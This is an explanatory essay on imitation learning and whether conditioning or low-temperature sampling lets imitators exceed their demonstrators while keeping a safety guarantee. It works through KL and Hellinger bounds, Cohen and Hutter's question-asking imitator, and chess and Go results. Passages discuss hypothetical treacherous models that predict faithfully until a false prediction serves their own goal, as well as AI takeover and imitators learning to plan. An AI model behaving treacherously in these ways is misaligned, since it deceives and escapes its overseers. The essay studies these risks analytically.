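# Exceeding the demonstrators by conditioned imitation, and what happens to imitation's safety guarantee

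## Imitators, demonstrators and what it means to condition

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of someone else doing it. Engineers have used it for self-driving cars, robot arms and game-playing programs. The first stage of training a large language model, in which the model learns to predict text that people wrote, is also imitation, on a very large scale. A program that behaves like the people it learned from should cause harm about as rarely as they do, but also be no better at the work. Conditioned imitation is meant to get past that limit while still only imitating. The user asks for behaviour that earned a high score, carries a "good" tag or comes from an expert, rather than typical behaviour.

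### Demonstrators, policies and runs

*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes the goal of imitation learning as acquiring a policy by observing one or more proficient agents, called the expert. "Demonstrator" is a more neutral word for the person, group or program whose recorded behaviour the model copies, whether or not that behaviour is any good. The formal setup in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) likewise lets the demonstrator follow an arbitrary policy, without assuming it is optimal. The imitator is the model that learns to reproduce the demonstrator's behaviour.

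A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. If a driver turns left at a certain junction seven times in ten, the driver's policy gives "left" a probability of 0.7 there. The situation can include everything that has happened so far. For a language model, the situation is the text up to this point, and the action is the next word or piece of a word. A run is one complete pass through a task, such as a drive, a game or an essay. Its return is the total reward collected along the way, such as the final score of the game. In plain imitation, the records contain only situations and actions, not rewards, so the imitator cannot tell a good run from a bad one.

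A harmful event, B for short, is any outcome that we want to stay as rare as it was under the demonstrators. It can result from several actions together. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use the example of a travel agent who picks restaurants for fussy clients. The event to avoid is a client quitting, which usually takes several poor recommendations.

Chance affects both what people do and how the world responds, so a demonstrator's policy produces a probability distribution over runs. P denotes this distribution, and Q denotes the imitator's. P(B) is the share of the demonstrators' runs in which the harm occurs, and Q(B) is the share of the imitator's.

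### What the training does

The standard method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as a prediction problem. The model receives a situation from the records and assigns a probability to each action. The training program then computes a loss, which is large if the model gave a low probability to the action that the demonstrator in fact took. With π(a | s) for the probability of action a in situation s, *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) gives the log loss as

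L(π) = the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs (s, a).

For the driver at the junction, the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the driver's proportions, including the proportion of wrong turns. A model that gives "left" a probability of 0.7 has an average loss of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.69 for a model that gives it 0.5. A model that gives 0.99 to "left", the driver's more frequent choice, has an average loss of 1.39, because on three days in ten it gave the actual turn a probability of only 1%.

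What holds for one step also holds for whole runs, because a model that fits the steps also fits the runs. The probability of a run is the product of the policy's probabilities for each action and the world's probabilities for each response. The logarithm of that product is a sum, and the world's part of the sum does not depend on the policy, as *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime* (2022) sets out.

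The distance that training closes is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = the sum, over all outcomes x, of P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

KL(P‖Q) is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats. The average log loss over whole runs equals KL(P‖Q) plus the entropy of P, which measures how unpredictable the demonstrators are. No model can reduce this entropy, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, lowering the loss means moving Q towards P.

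The order of the two distributions matters. Take just two outcomes, harm and no harm, and suppose that the demonstrators cause harm in 1% of runs and the imitator in 10%. Then

KL(P‖Q) = 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) ≈ 0.071 nats,

KL(Q‖P) = 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.99) ≈ 0.144 nats.

If the demonstrators never cause the harm, the first figure is still only 0.105 and the second is infinite. Log loss corresponds to the first, so a tenfold rise in a rare harm adds rather little to the quantity that training reduces. This is one reason to use the phrase "close to the demonstrators" with some care. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points to another: the loss averages over situations that the demonstrators reached, so a model with a low loss may still err badly in situations that only its own mistakes lead to.

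### Asking for part of the distribution

To condition a distribution on C is to discard every case in which C fails and to scale up the rest so that the probabilities again add up to one:

P(x | C) = P(x) / P(C) if C holds for x, and 0 if it does not.

Suppose a school has 1,000 student essays, each with its grade written at the top, and 100 of them have an A. A model learns to predict the grade and then the essay. Without a prompt, it writes a typical grade followed by a typical essay. If the user writes the A and lets the model continue, the result should look like an essay drawn at random from the 100 with an A. The average quality goes up, but an ideal model still writes only essays that these students might have written.

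Asking for an A essay also reproduces the other traits that A essays share. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 essays are copies of published work, and that 10 of those got an A because the teacher didn't notice. Plain imitation then produces a plagiarised essay 2% of the time, and asking for an A produces one 10% of the time. If the teacher had caught and failed all 20, asking for an A would never produce one.

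With language models the usual way to condition is to write a prompt. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how this makes a rudimentary assistant out of a base model, that is, a model that has learned only to predict text. The user's question goes into a transcript of a conversation with a helpful assistant, and the model continues the transcript. It is still predicting, but the most probable continuation is now a helpful answer. (Developers then usually add post-training, which adjusts the model itself.)

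A prompt can only contain things that could have appeared in the data. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a diamond in a vault watched by a camera. One can condition on the camera showing the diamond, but not on the diamond being there, so a thief who puts a picture of it in front of the lens also satisfies the condition. Similarly, prompting the essay model with an A conditions on the grade, not on the essay being good. Conditioning also works backwards, from a result to its probable causes. In Hubinger and colleagues' example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it was very likely already there yesterday. An A at the top of the page makes an able student more probable, but also a lenient teacher or a copied text.

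In practice C takes three forms:

- The records pair each run with its score, and the user asks for a high one, as with the models known as decision transformers.
- Someone has marked the training text with tags such as "good" and "bad", and the user puts the "good" tag in front.
- The records carry no special label, and the prompt describes the author as an expert, so that the likeliest continuation is one that an expert would have written.

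### The ceiling and the guarantee

The informal argument about imitation depends on Q, the distribution of the imitator's runs, being close to P, the distribution of the demonstrators' runs. If it is, the imitator's average return is about the same as the demonstrators', which is the ceiling on its performance, and about the same share of its runs contain a harmful event, which is the safety guarantee.

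Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis say the ceiling often confuses newcomers, who wonder how an imitator could outperform its expert. They answer that it is generally not designed to. An imitator that only matches its expert can still be useful, since it may be faster and cheaper and does not need a person present when a decision is made.

For some purposes, matching the demonstrators is not enough. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, accept that imitating people reproduces many human abilities to a competent level, but think it unlikely that imitation alone can exceed human ability on many important tasks. One reason they give is that an imitator inherits its demonstrators' errors of reasoning. For example, a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits. They would rather have systems learn from the results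 of their own actions, as AlphaProof did. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs created by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Another route is to infer the demonstrators' goal and pursue it more effectively. Both routes can exceed the demonstrators' ability, but they do so by optimising for an outcome, which gives no particular reason to expect the system to keep the resemblance to people that the safety guarantee depended on.

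Conditioning looks attractive against this background because the ceiling is about averages. Any group of demonstrators has good days and bad days, strong members and weak ones. An imitator that produced only the top tenth of their runs would beat the average demonstrator and would still, in a sense, be doing what demonstrators do. (A plain imitator can sometimes beat its demonstrators as well, under conditions that need separate treatment.)

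The alignment researcher Paul Christiano states imitation's safety guarantee plainly in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the reference site Arbital. An agent that predicts what its user would do and then does it, a "copycat", "never does anything you wouldn't do". It will not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, defend the claim for human extinction. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they had such control. An imitator that seized control and let humanity die out would therefore be a terrible imitation, and easy to detect. They contrast imitators with long-term planning agents, which are trained to be as competent as possible and not to resemble people. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, makes a more everyday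 argument. It says that programmers who write down a reward tend to overlook odd ways of earning it, whereas a demonstration shows how to do the job as well as what the job is.

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, objects to the guarantee. People plan, he argues, so a flexible model that imitates their decisions well has probably learned some approximation of planning, and might plan in ways they would not. Cohen and Hutter reply that even very thorough human planning is easy to distinguish from planning that involves taking over the world as a precaution, and that a capable imitator would learn the difference.

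Christiano's worry is different and concerns imitators that cannot match the demonstrator exactly. In Arbital's essay, a person stacks blocks in three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time; otherwise the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. By many natural measures, including KL divergence, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time. Under KL(Q‖P), constant failure scores ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0 nats, while any chance of a slow success, which the person never shows, makes the divergence infinite. Under KL(P‖Q), the order that log loss uses, the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does, so it cannot distinguish better behavior from worse. Cohen and Hutter's argument is persuasive for an imitator that has succeeded, but it is less clear how far it covers one that only approximates the demonstrator, as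 every real imitator does.

### Skill and good intentions

"Good behaviour" can mean quality, which is how well a run does the job, or alignment, which is about what the agent is trying to do. Requests for good behaviour easily confuse the two. The essay *an anthropomorphic ai dilemma* defines intent alignment as getting artificial systems to try to do what people would want of them after full reflection, which doesn't specify how able the systems are. A demonstrator may be skilled but ill-intentioned, like an embezzler who keeps immaculate books, or kind but incompetent, like a well-meaning nurse who gives the wrong dose.

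Careless and dishonest demonstrators both do harm, but a request for higher quality can affect them in opposite ways. Suppose the records come from 1,000 bookkeepers, one run from each. Fifty are honest but so careless that their clients lose money, and five are embezzlers whose accounts look excellent. Harm then occurs in 55 of the 1,000 runs, or 5.5%. Conditioning on the neatest tenth of the accounts removes all the careless bookkeepers but keeps all the embezzlers, so harm occurs in 5 of the remaining 100 runs. The overall rate of harm barely falls, from 5.5% to 5%, while the rate of embezzlement rises from 0.5% to 5%. If the skilled bookkeepers had also been the honest ones, the same request would have removed both kinds of harm. We can infer intentions from a quality label only to the extent that the two are correlated among the demonstrators.

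When the request is modest, conditioning can arguably let an imitator exceed the demonstrators without losing the safety guarantee, since a tenth of the demonstrators' runs is still a large and ordinary sample of what they do. The guarantee is harder to keep as requests become more ambitious. Very few essays, and perhaps none in the records, are better than anything the teacher has marked in twenty years, and whoever or whatever wrote one may have little in common with the students whose good behaviour made imitation look safe.

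## What plain imitation guarantees about harmful events

When nobody requests good behaviour, the strength of imitation's safety guarantee depends on how exact the imitation is and on what we assume about the demonstrators. We need this baseline before asking how such a request affects the guarantee.

### Exact imitation

Suppose the imitator gives every action exactly the demonstrator's probability, in every situation that can arise. Every run x then has Q(x) = P(x), and adding up the runs in which a harm B occurs gives

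Q(B) = P(B).

This holds for all events at once, so nobody has to define the harm or think of it in advance. The only assumption about the world is that it responds to the imitator as it would have to the demonstrator.

### One mistake leads to another

Real imitators make mistakes, and one mistake can lead to more by taking the imitator outside the recorded situations, as when a car drifts towards the verge. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the resulting loss. Let a run have T steps, and let ε be the rate at which the imitator picks a wrong action in situations that the demonstrator reached. The chance that the first mistake falls on any given step is at most ε, and in the worst case that step and all later ones are lost. A mistake on the first step loses T steps, one on the second loses T − 1, and so on, so the expected loss is at most εT(T+1)/2,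 which is never more than T²ε.

For a drive of 1,000 actions and an error rate of one in 10,000, that comes to about 50 lost steps. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the total would be 0.1. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the bound as the smaller of T and T²ε, for a demonstrator who always does the same thing in the same situation. According to *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021), Ross and Bagnell also showed that behaviour cloning cannot in general improve on the factor T². With a different training scheme they reduced the factor to T, but only for environments in which an agent can more or less recover from a mistake.

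The T² applies to costs that pile up over a run. For a single event the damage is smaller. Until its first mistake the imitator is doing what the demonstrator would have done, and the chance of any mistake at all is at most Tε, so

Q(B) ≤ P(B) + Tε.

In the example, Tε is 10%, which is tolerable if B is a late arrival. But if B is a fatal crash that the demonstrators cause once in a million drives, the bound still allows the imitator to cause one on one drive in ten.

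### A bound from log loss

Foster and colleagues measure the error over whole runs instead of single steps. Their yardstick is the squared Hellinger distance,

D² = the sum, over all runs x, of ( √P(x) − √Q(x) )²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no run in common. Suppose that training picks, from a finite set Π of candidate policies, the one with the lowest log loss on n independently recorded runs, and that the demonstrator's own policy is in Π. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

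D² ≤ 2 ln( |Π| / δ ) / n.

Suppose a candidate policy with run distribution Q is at squared distance D² from the demonstrator, whose distribution is P. For a run drawn from P, the average of √(Q(x)/P(x)) is the sum of √(P(x)Q(x)), which equals 1 − D²/2. The product of these square roots over n runs therefore averages (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most exp(−nD²/2). Training can select this candidate over the true policy only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is also at most exp(−nD²/2). The chance that this happens for any of the |Π| candidates at least this far away is then at most |Π| exp(−nD²/2). Setting this equal to δ and solving for D² gives the bound, including the constant 2.

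For an event that the demonstrators never cause, P(x) is zero on every run in B, and those runs alone contribute Q(B) to the sum. Hence Q(B) ≤ D². For other events, merging all runs into "harm" and "no harm" cannot increase the distance, which gives

Q(B) ≤ ( √P(B) + D )².

With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded runs and 99% confidence, D² is at most 0.0037. So a harm the demonstrators never cause occurs in at most 0.37% of the imitator's runs. A harm they cause in 0.1% of their runs could occur in up to 0.85% of the imitator's.

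The formula does not include the length of the run, T. Errors can still compound, but D² already accounts for this because a run that goes wrong early counts as a different run. A deterministic demonstrator never departs from its own behavior, so the probability that the imitator departs from it is at most D², and the expected loss is at most D² times the most that a run can lose. If each step can lose up to one unit, this bound grows in proportion to T for a given D², not T².

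The most important assumption is the size of Π. If every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit parameters counts as a separate candidate, ln |Π| is about 11 billion, and the bound drops below 1 only after more than 22 billion recorded runs. Networks usually learn from far less data than such counts suggest, so this is a weakness of the bound, not a prediction that imitation will fail. Still, the formula gives no usable figure for a large model.

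In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025) show how imitation can fail when the set of policies is too large. Suppose there are two theories of correctness. Under the first, only 0 is ever correct, and under the second, both 0 and 1 always are. If the first is true, every demonstration is a 0, which also fits the second. A model free to adopt any policy that either theory permits can then reproduce the demonstrations perfectly, with the lowest possible log loss on them, and still answer 1 to every new question. To avoid this, they stop trying to model how demonstrators choose among correct answers. They assume only a short list of candidate theories of correctness and give a different learning rule, which needs an amount of data that grows with the logarithm of the list's length. This protects against wrong answers but, unlike exact imitation, requires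 someone to specify what "wrong" might mean.

If the demonstrator's policy isn't in Π, the length of the run matters again. Rohatgi and Block (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that a model trained with any objective in the style of next-token prediction can be worse than the best policy in Π by a factor that grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence.

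### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

The Hellinger bound also doesn't depend on how rare a harm was to begin with. In the example above, a one-in-a-billion event gets the same ceiling of 0.37% as an event that never happens. Cohen and colleagues object to guarantees of this kind. They argue that a rise from one in a billion to 1% should worry us much more than a rise from 1% to 2%, because people have good reasons for keeping the probability of the most devastating outcomes far below 1%. They also drop the assumption of independent runs, so their imitator has to learn on the job, in one unbroken history, starting from ignorance. It cannot start over after a mistake, just as a sales representative who offends a client cannot restart the relationship.

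It works in four steps, which it repeats each time an action is due:

1. It holds a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. It multiplies each weight by the probability that the model gave to the actions the demonstrator actually took, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Only the demonstrator's own actions count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps a top set. The model in place n stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of the first n, where α is a small number chosen in advance. The top set therefore never has more than 1/α members.
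3. For each action, it takes the lowest probability that any model in the top set gives, and it performs the action with that probability.
4. These minimums add up to less than one if the models disagree. With the leftover probability, θ, it asks the demonstrator to choose the action.

Take a driver who at a certain junction turns left with probability 0.70, turns right with 0.29 and runs the red light with 0.01. The top set contains this true model and a rival with 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01. The minimums are 0.60, 0.29 and 0.01, which add up to 0.90, so the imitator asks 10% of the time. Had one of the models given the red light a probability of zero, the imitator would never have run it on its own initiative. (In later work on reinforcement learning, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, use a cautious imitator of this sort as an anchor for optimisation.)

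Running the light now has a total probability of 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.011, slightly more than the driver's own. This is the general pattern. As long as the true model is in the top set, the imitator never gives an action more than the demonstrator's probability when acting alone, and asking adds at most θ times that probability. So

the imitator's probability of an action ≤ (1 + θ) × the demonstrator's.

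The imitator never takes an action that the demonstrator never takes. At each step, its probability of taking any other action is at most twice the demonstrator's, and this factor approaches 1 as the imitator's rate of asking questions falls to zero.

### The theorems

Let w be the prior weight of the true model, |A| the number of available actions, and E the event that the true model stays in the top set forever. Let s = |A| (24/w + 12) / α³.

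By Theorem 2, E has probability at least 1 − α/w. The reciprocal of the true model's weight does not rise on average as evidence comes in, so the weight is unlikely to fall from w to α.

Theorem 1 limits the imitator's questions by bounding the expected sum of θ³ over all time by s. This sum can only be finite if θ shrinks towards zero, but θ can shrink slowly. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of cubes would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask roughly 2,000 questions in its first million steps and never stop entirely.

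Theorems 4 and 5 carry these facts over to whole histories. By Theorem 4, over the first t steps and given E,

KL(Q‖P) ≤ s^(1/3) t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² − ln(1 − α/w),

so the divergence per step tends to zero. The imitator's distribution comes first here, which is the order that becomes infinite if the imitator does anything the demonstrator never would. Theorem 5 concerns a harmful event B within the first t steps:

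Q(B and E) ≤ t²s / [ ln( t²s / 27P(B) ) − 3 ln ln( 1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / 3P(B)^(1/3) ) ]³.

The formula is less forbidding than it looks. Multiplying the factors (1 + θ) along a history bounds how much more probable the imitator can make it. If questions were equally frequent in all histories, that would almost finish the proof. But B might consist of just those unlucky histories in which the models keep disagreeing and the imitator keeps asking. Allowing for that, the proof arrives at

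Q(B and E) ≤ P(B) · exp( ( t²s / Q(B and E) )^(1/3) ),

and solving for Q(B and E) gives the theorem. As P(B) goes to zero, so does the bound, but only about as fast as an inverse power of the logarithm of 1/P(B).

### The travel agency, and the theorem with its numbers in

Cohen and colleagues test the method on the travel agent with three fussy clients. For each request, the agent decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features, such as a Michelin star. The probability of a yes is 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the feature. With 12 such probabilities, there are 3¹², or 531,441, candidate models of the agent. A client quits once some other set of probabilities explains the recommendations more than 100 times better than the client's own tastes do.

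With α at 10⁻¹⁴, the imitator asked about 487 questions on average in 2¹⁵ = 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of 20 runs. Requests arrive on three steps in eight, so it asked for help with about 4% of requests. At step 1,000, for one combination of features for the second client, the models in the top set gave probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44. The model with by far the most weight gave 0.22, but the imitator cautiously used the lowest value, 0.11. Having no losses in 20 runs is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14% per run.

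The theorems cannot explain this success. Assume that the imitator starts with equal weights, so that w = 3⁻¹². With 17 possible actions (16 combinations and doing nothing), s is about 2.2 × 10⁵⁰. Theorem 1 then limits the sum of θ³ to 2.2 × 10⁵⁰, while the sum over 32,768 steps cannot exceed 32,768 in any case. In Theorem 5, (t²s)^(1/3) comes to about 6 × 10¹⁹. The bound on Q(B and E) therefore falls below 1 only if

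P(B) < e^(−6 × 10¹⁹),

a decimal point followed by some 27 billion billion zeros. For comparison, take a client for whom the agent should say yes to some feature two times in three. Seven refusals in a row at the start are enough to make this client quit, and they have a probability of (1/3)⁷, or 1 in 2,187. The agent's own rate of losing clients is at least that high.

Changing α doesn't make the bound useful. Raising it to 10⁻⁸ lowers the exponent to 6 × 10¹³, but the true model then has a 0.5% chance of dropping out of the top set. In this example, even a crude bound does better. Probabilities at most double at each step, so Q(B and E) ≤ 2ᵗ P(B). This is informative once P(B) is below about e^(−22,700), which is still far too small a threshold to be useful.

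Theorem 5 is therefore a result about limits, guaranteeing that a sufficiently improbable harm stays improbable. No record of human behaviour could show that a harm is as improbable as the theorem requires. Cohen and colleagues call the bound's dependence on α and w disappointing and suspect that better bounds exist.

The guarantee is much stronger for harms that the demonstrator never causes. Given E, the imitator causes them with probability exactly zero, so their overall probability is at most α/w, or about 5 in a billion here, however long the imitator runs. One such harm is sending the client who always insists on a Michelin star to a restaurant without one. Others are hard to find outside a toy example, since a real person's policy probably gives few actions a probability of exactly zero.

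### How much the premises ask for

These results assume that the true demonstrator is among the candidate models. Cohen and colleagues call this infeasible in many real settings and leave approximate models to later work. They also give no general advice on choosing α. It should be a few orders of magnitude below w, but nobody knows w for a real person.

Michael Cohen presented the result on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), and the main dispute was over how small w might be. The concern was treacherous models, which predict the demonstrator well until a false prediction would serve a goal of their own. Paul Christiano described a hard case with N models, one of them correct, and N dangerous decisions. At one decision, unknown in advance, all the wrong models predict the same catastrophic action. At each of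 the others, a single wrong model disagrees with the rest. The imitator cannot tell which kind of decision it faces, so it has to ask the demonstrator every time, and the number of questions grows like 1/w. Christiano guessed that w for a human being is below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴.

Cohen conceded the point about the worst case, and added that the proved bound is even worse, but he thought the case preposterous in practice. He argued that most wrong models would fail on the first page of real data, which would quickly raise the true model's weight. The outcome would then depend on how much prior weight the treacherous models have compared with the true one. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Christiano replied that if the true model takes even 100 bits more to write down than an effective treacherous one, that ratio is 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, and a scheme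 whose demands grow in proportion to it is unworkable. Cohen expected the true model to be shorter, because a treacherous model has to compute the truth and also when to depart from it. Christiano answered that a part of a program is not always simpler than the whole. Neither had a way to measure the ratio, and the scheme's practical demands depend on it.

It is also unclear whether anyone could run such a scheme. The toy imitator keeps an explicit list of its half-million models, whereas ordinary training produces a single network and no list of alternatives to check. In the same discussion, Evan Hubinger attributed most of the danger to the ways neural network training departs from this ideal of weighing hypotheses.

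Theorems 4 and 5 assume that the world and the demonstrator are "fair", meaning that neither reacts to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. A client who learns that a program wrote the last email may well answer differently, which would break this assumption. Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, pointed out that an action is a physically different event when a machine performs it instead of a person, and that an attacker might exploit the difference. The demonstrator also has to be available whenever the imitator asks for help, which is easy to arrange in a travel agency but hard in a car moving at 100 kilometres an hour.

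Other constructions also need assumptions about the demonstrator. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, consider a learner that can consult a mentor and tries to maximise its chance of never making an irreparable mistake. They prove that, in general, any such learner either asks for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. For a mentor whose policy comes from a class that is learnable in the usual sense, they give an algorithm whose rate of asking and regret (its shortfall compared with the mentor) both tend to zero.

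### Harm that the demonstrators do themselves

Each of these upper bounds on Q(B) is at least P(B). An exact imitator of the 1,000 bookkeepers in the earlier example would harm its clients in 5.5% of runs and embezzle in 0.5%. Asking for help does not change this, because an imitator that is unsure what an embezzler would do gets its answer from the embezzler. The guarantee also limits only the rate of harm, not the total, so a firm that ran this imitator a million times would see about 5,000 cases of embezzlement.

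P(B) is also the probability of harm if the demonstrators had acted in the imitator's place, which can differ from the rate of harm in the records. Suppose a clerk would steal from the safe if left alone with it, but the employer never left the clerk alone, so the records show no theft. If the firm then leaves a faithful imitator alone with the safe, the imitator steals, and every bound above still holds. Cohen and Hutter face the same problem in part of their argument about extinction. Their claim about what people would do with total control over humanity is a judgement about human character, and there can be no direct record of such behaviour.

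## Whether an imitator can beat its demonstrators without being asked to

An exact imitator matches its demonstrators' average performance as well as their rate of harm. But an imitator can outperform every one of its demonstrators, even without a label or prompt for better work. The simplest way is to pick the most probable action each time instead of sampling actions in the demonstrators' proportions. Engineers do this routinely, but even this moves the imitator away from the distribution that the safety guarantee covers.

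### Plain sampling and the best demonstrator

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, use the word "transcendence" for a model that earns a higher average reward than the best of the demonstrators who produced its data. They first prove that plain imitation cannot achieve this if all k demonstrators face the same situations equally often. The model's probabilities are then the average of the demonstrators' probabilities, so its expected reward R is the average of theirs:

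R(imitator) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_k) / k ≤ the largest of R₁, …, R_k.

A plain imitator of nine beginners and one master therefore does better than the beginners but much worse than the master.

### Lowering the temperature

The temperature, τ, is a setting that controls how a program picks actions from a model's probabilities. In the usual form, which Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, write out, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to one:

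p_τ(a | s) = p(a | s)^(1/τ) / the sum over all actions b of p(b | s)^(1/τ).

At τ = 1 nothing changes. Below 1, probable actions gain at the expense of improbable ones, which is why people also call this sharpening. As τ approaches zero, the program always takes the most probable action. (The proofs by Zhang and colleagues use a slightly different formula with the same limit.)

Suppose three chess players work through three puzzles, each with one good move and one tempting blunder. Anna always blunders in the first puzzle, Ben in the second and Carla in the third, so each solves two out of three. In every puzzle, two of the three players find the good move, so a model that imitates all three gives it a probability of 2/3. With plain sampling (temperature τ = 1), the imitator picks the good move 67% of the time, as often as each player does. At τ = 0.5 it picks the good move with probability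 (2/3)² / ((2/3)² + (1/3)²), or 80%. At τ = 0.25 the probability is 94%, and near zero the imitator almost always solves all three puzzles, which none of the players can do.

The errors cancel because the demonstrators make different mistakes. If Anna and Ben had made the same mistake in the first puzzle, lowering the temperature would reduce the imitator's success rate there from one in three to zero.

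However, the model can learn to play the best move even when most players miss it. Suppose ten players each know the best move in a different tenth of all positions and otherwise pick at random among 20 moves. Each finds the best move 14.5% of the time. A model that imitates all ten gives the best move a probability of 14.5% in every position and each alternative only 4.5%, so at a low temperature it always plays the best move. Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They also show that a single demonstrator is enough if their mistakes are random, because the best action is then still the most probable.

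It matters that the puzzles come one at a time. If all three came up in order in one game, an ideal model would also use the earlier moves as evidence of who is playing. A good first move rules out Anna and a good second move rules out Ben, which leaves only Carla, who always blunders in the third position. The imitator would then make exactly one blunder per game at any temperature. Real players are less regular, but the example shows that a model that identifies its demonstrator too well loses the benefit of the vote.

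### The evidence from chess and Go

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on about a billion games from the chess site Lichess. They trained 50-million-parameter networks to predict the text of game records, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The records included moves and results, but no board, rules or ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

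At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, though the paper elsewhere gives about 1450 for the 1000 model. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players. In 100 games by the 1000 model, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move over plain sampling, and by more than 5 points in some positions. This unevenness fits the idea that the vote mostly removes occasional blunders.

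Their explanation for the 1500 model is that stronger players' errors are less diverse. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random slips, but that a 1500 player differs from a 2000 player in more than random slips. In positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games, the players' choices did vary less as the rating cap rose. This is fairly weak support, because such positions are mostly openings and variety among players' moves does not show that their errors cancel out. All three models also ended up near 1500, which would also happen if a small network playing without a board couldn't get much stronger.

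An older family of chess programs, Maia, shows the same effect. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare the version trained on players rated around 1100 to a committee of such players. It plays above their level because their idiosyncratic mistakes average out, though it still makes many human blunders. Zhang and Malach (2024) report in a blog post, also called *Transcendence*, that this version consistently plays at around 1500 and that it inspired their experiments.

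Plain sampling can even fall short of the demonstrators' average. In *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves in Go?*, Hsueh and Ikeda (2024) tested a Go network that predicts human moves at a stated rank, playing 200 games against each of three programs of about the same rank. When the program always played the network's most probable move, it won 82.5%, 97.5% and 96% of games. When it sampled moves in proportion to their probabilities, it won only 28%, 38.5% and 24.5%. Hsueh and Ikeda suspect that the network has not learned the players' habits perfectly and that one terrible move can lose a game. Temperatures between about 0.83 and 0.95, combined with a small correction that favours moves near the previous one, brought the win rate close to the 50% expected between equal players. So a low temperature partly serves to correct the imitator's own errors, before it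 corrects any of the demonstrators'. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) likewise note that imitation may not match expert players in chess and Go.

In language models, the benefit of lowering the temperature depends on which answers the model already assigns high probability to. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, lowered the temperature of a base model, Qwen2.5-7B, to 0.25. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose from 39.0% to 63.1%. On graduate-level science questions, where its accuracy was already close to that of guessing, it rose only from 28.6% to 31.4%.

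### Pooling what different people know

The proof that plain sampling cannot beat the best demonstrator assumes that everyone answers every kind of question equally often, but people tend to write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% in the other's, and each writes 90% of the texts in their own field. Across both fields, each is right 60% of the time. A plain imitator sampled at an ordinary temperature is right with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 84%.

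Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill selection", and the cancelling of errors "skill denoising". For two demonstrators a and b, they show that selection can beat both only if the average over questions of

(a's reward − b's reward) × (a's share of the answers − b's share of the answers)

is positive. In other words, whoever is better at a question must also tend to be the one who answers it.

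Experiments with simulated experts who write about invented people and places tested both effects. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, a small language model reached over 80% accuracy at low temperature but stayed near 20% at a temperature of 1. When experts wrote mostly about what they knew, models trained on enough experts came close to perfect accuracy, even when each expert knew only 10% or 1% of the facts.

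A harder test, "skill generalization", used questions that need two facts when no single expert knew both, such as the capital of the country where a person was born. The model answered 34% of these correctly, against 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it could write out the intermediate step, it got over 60%, because some expert could answer each step separately.

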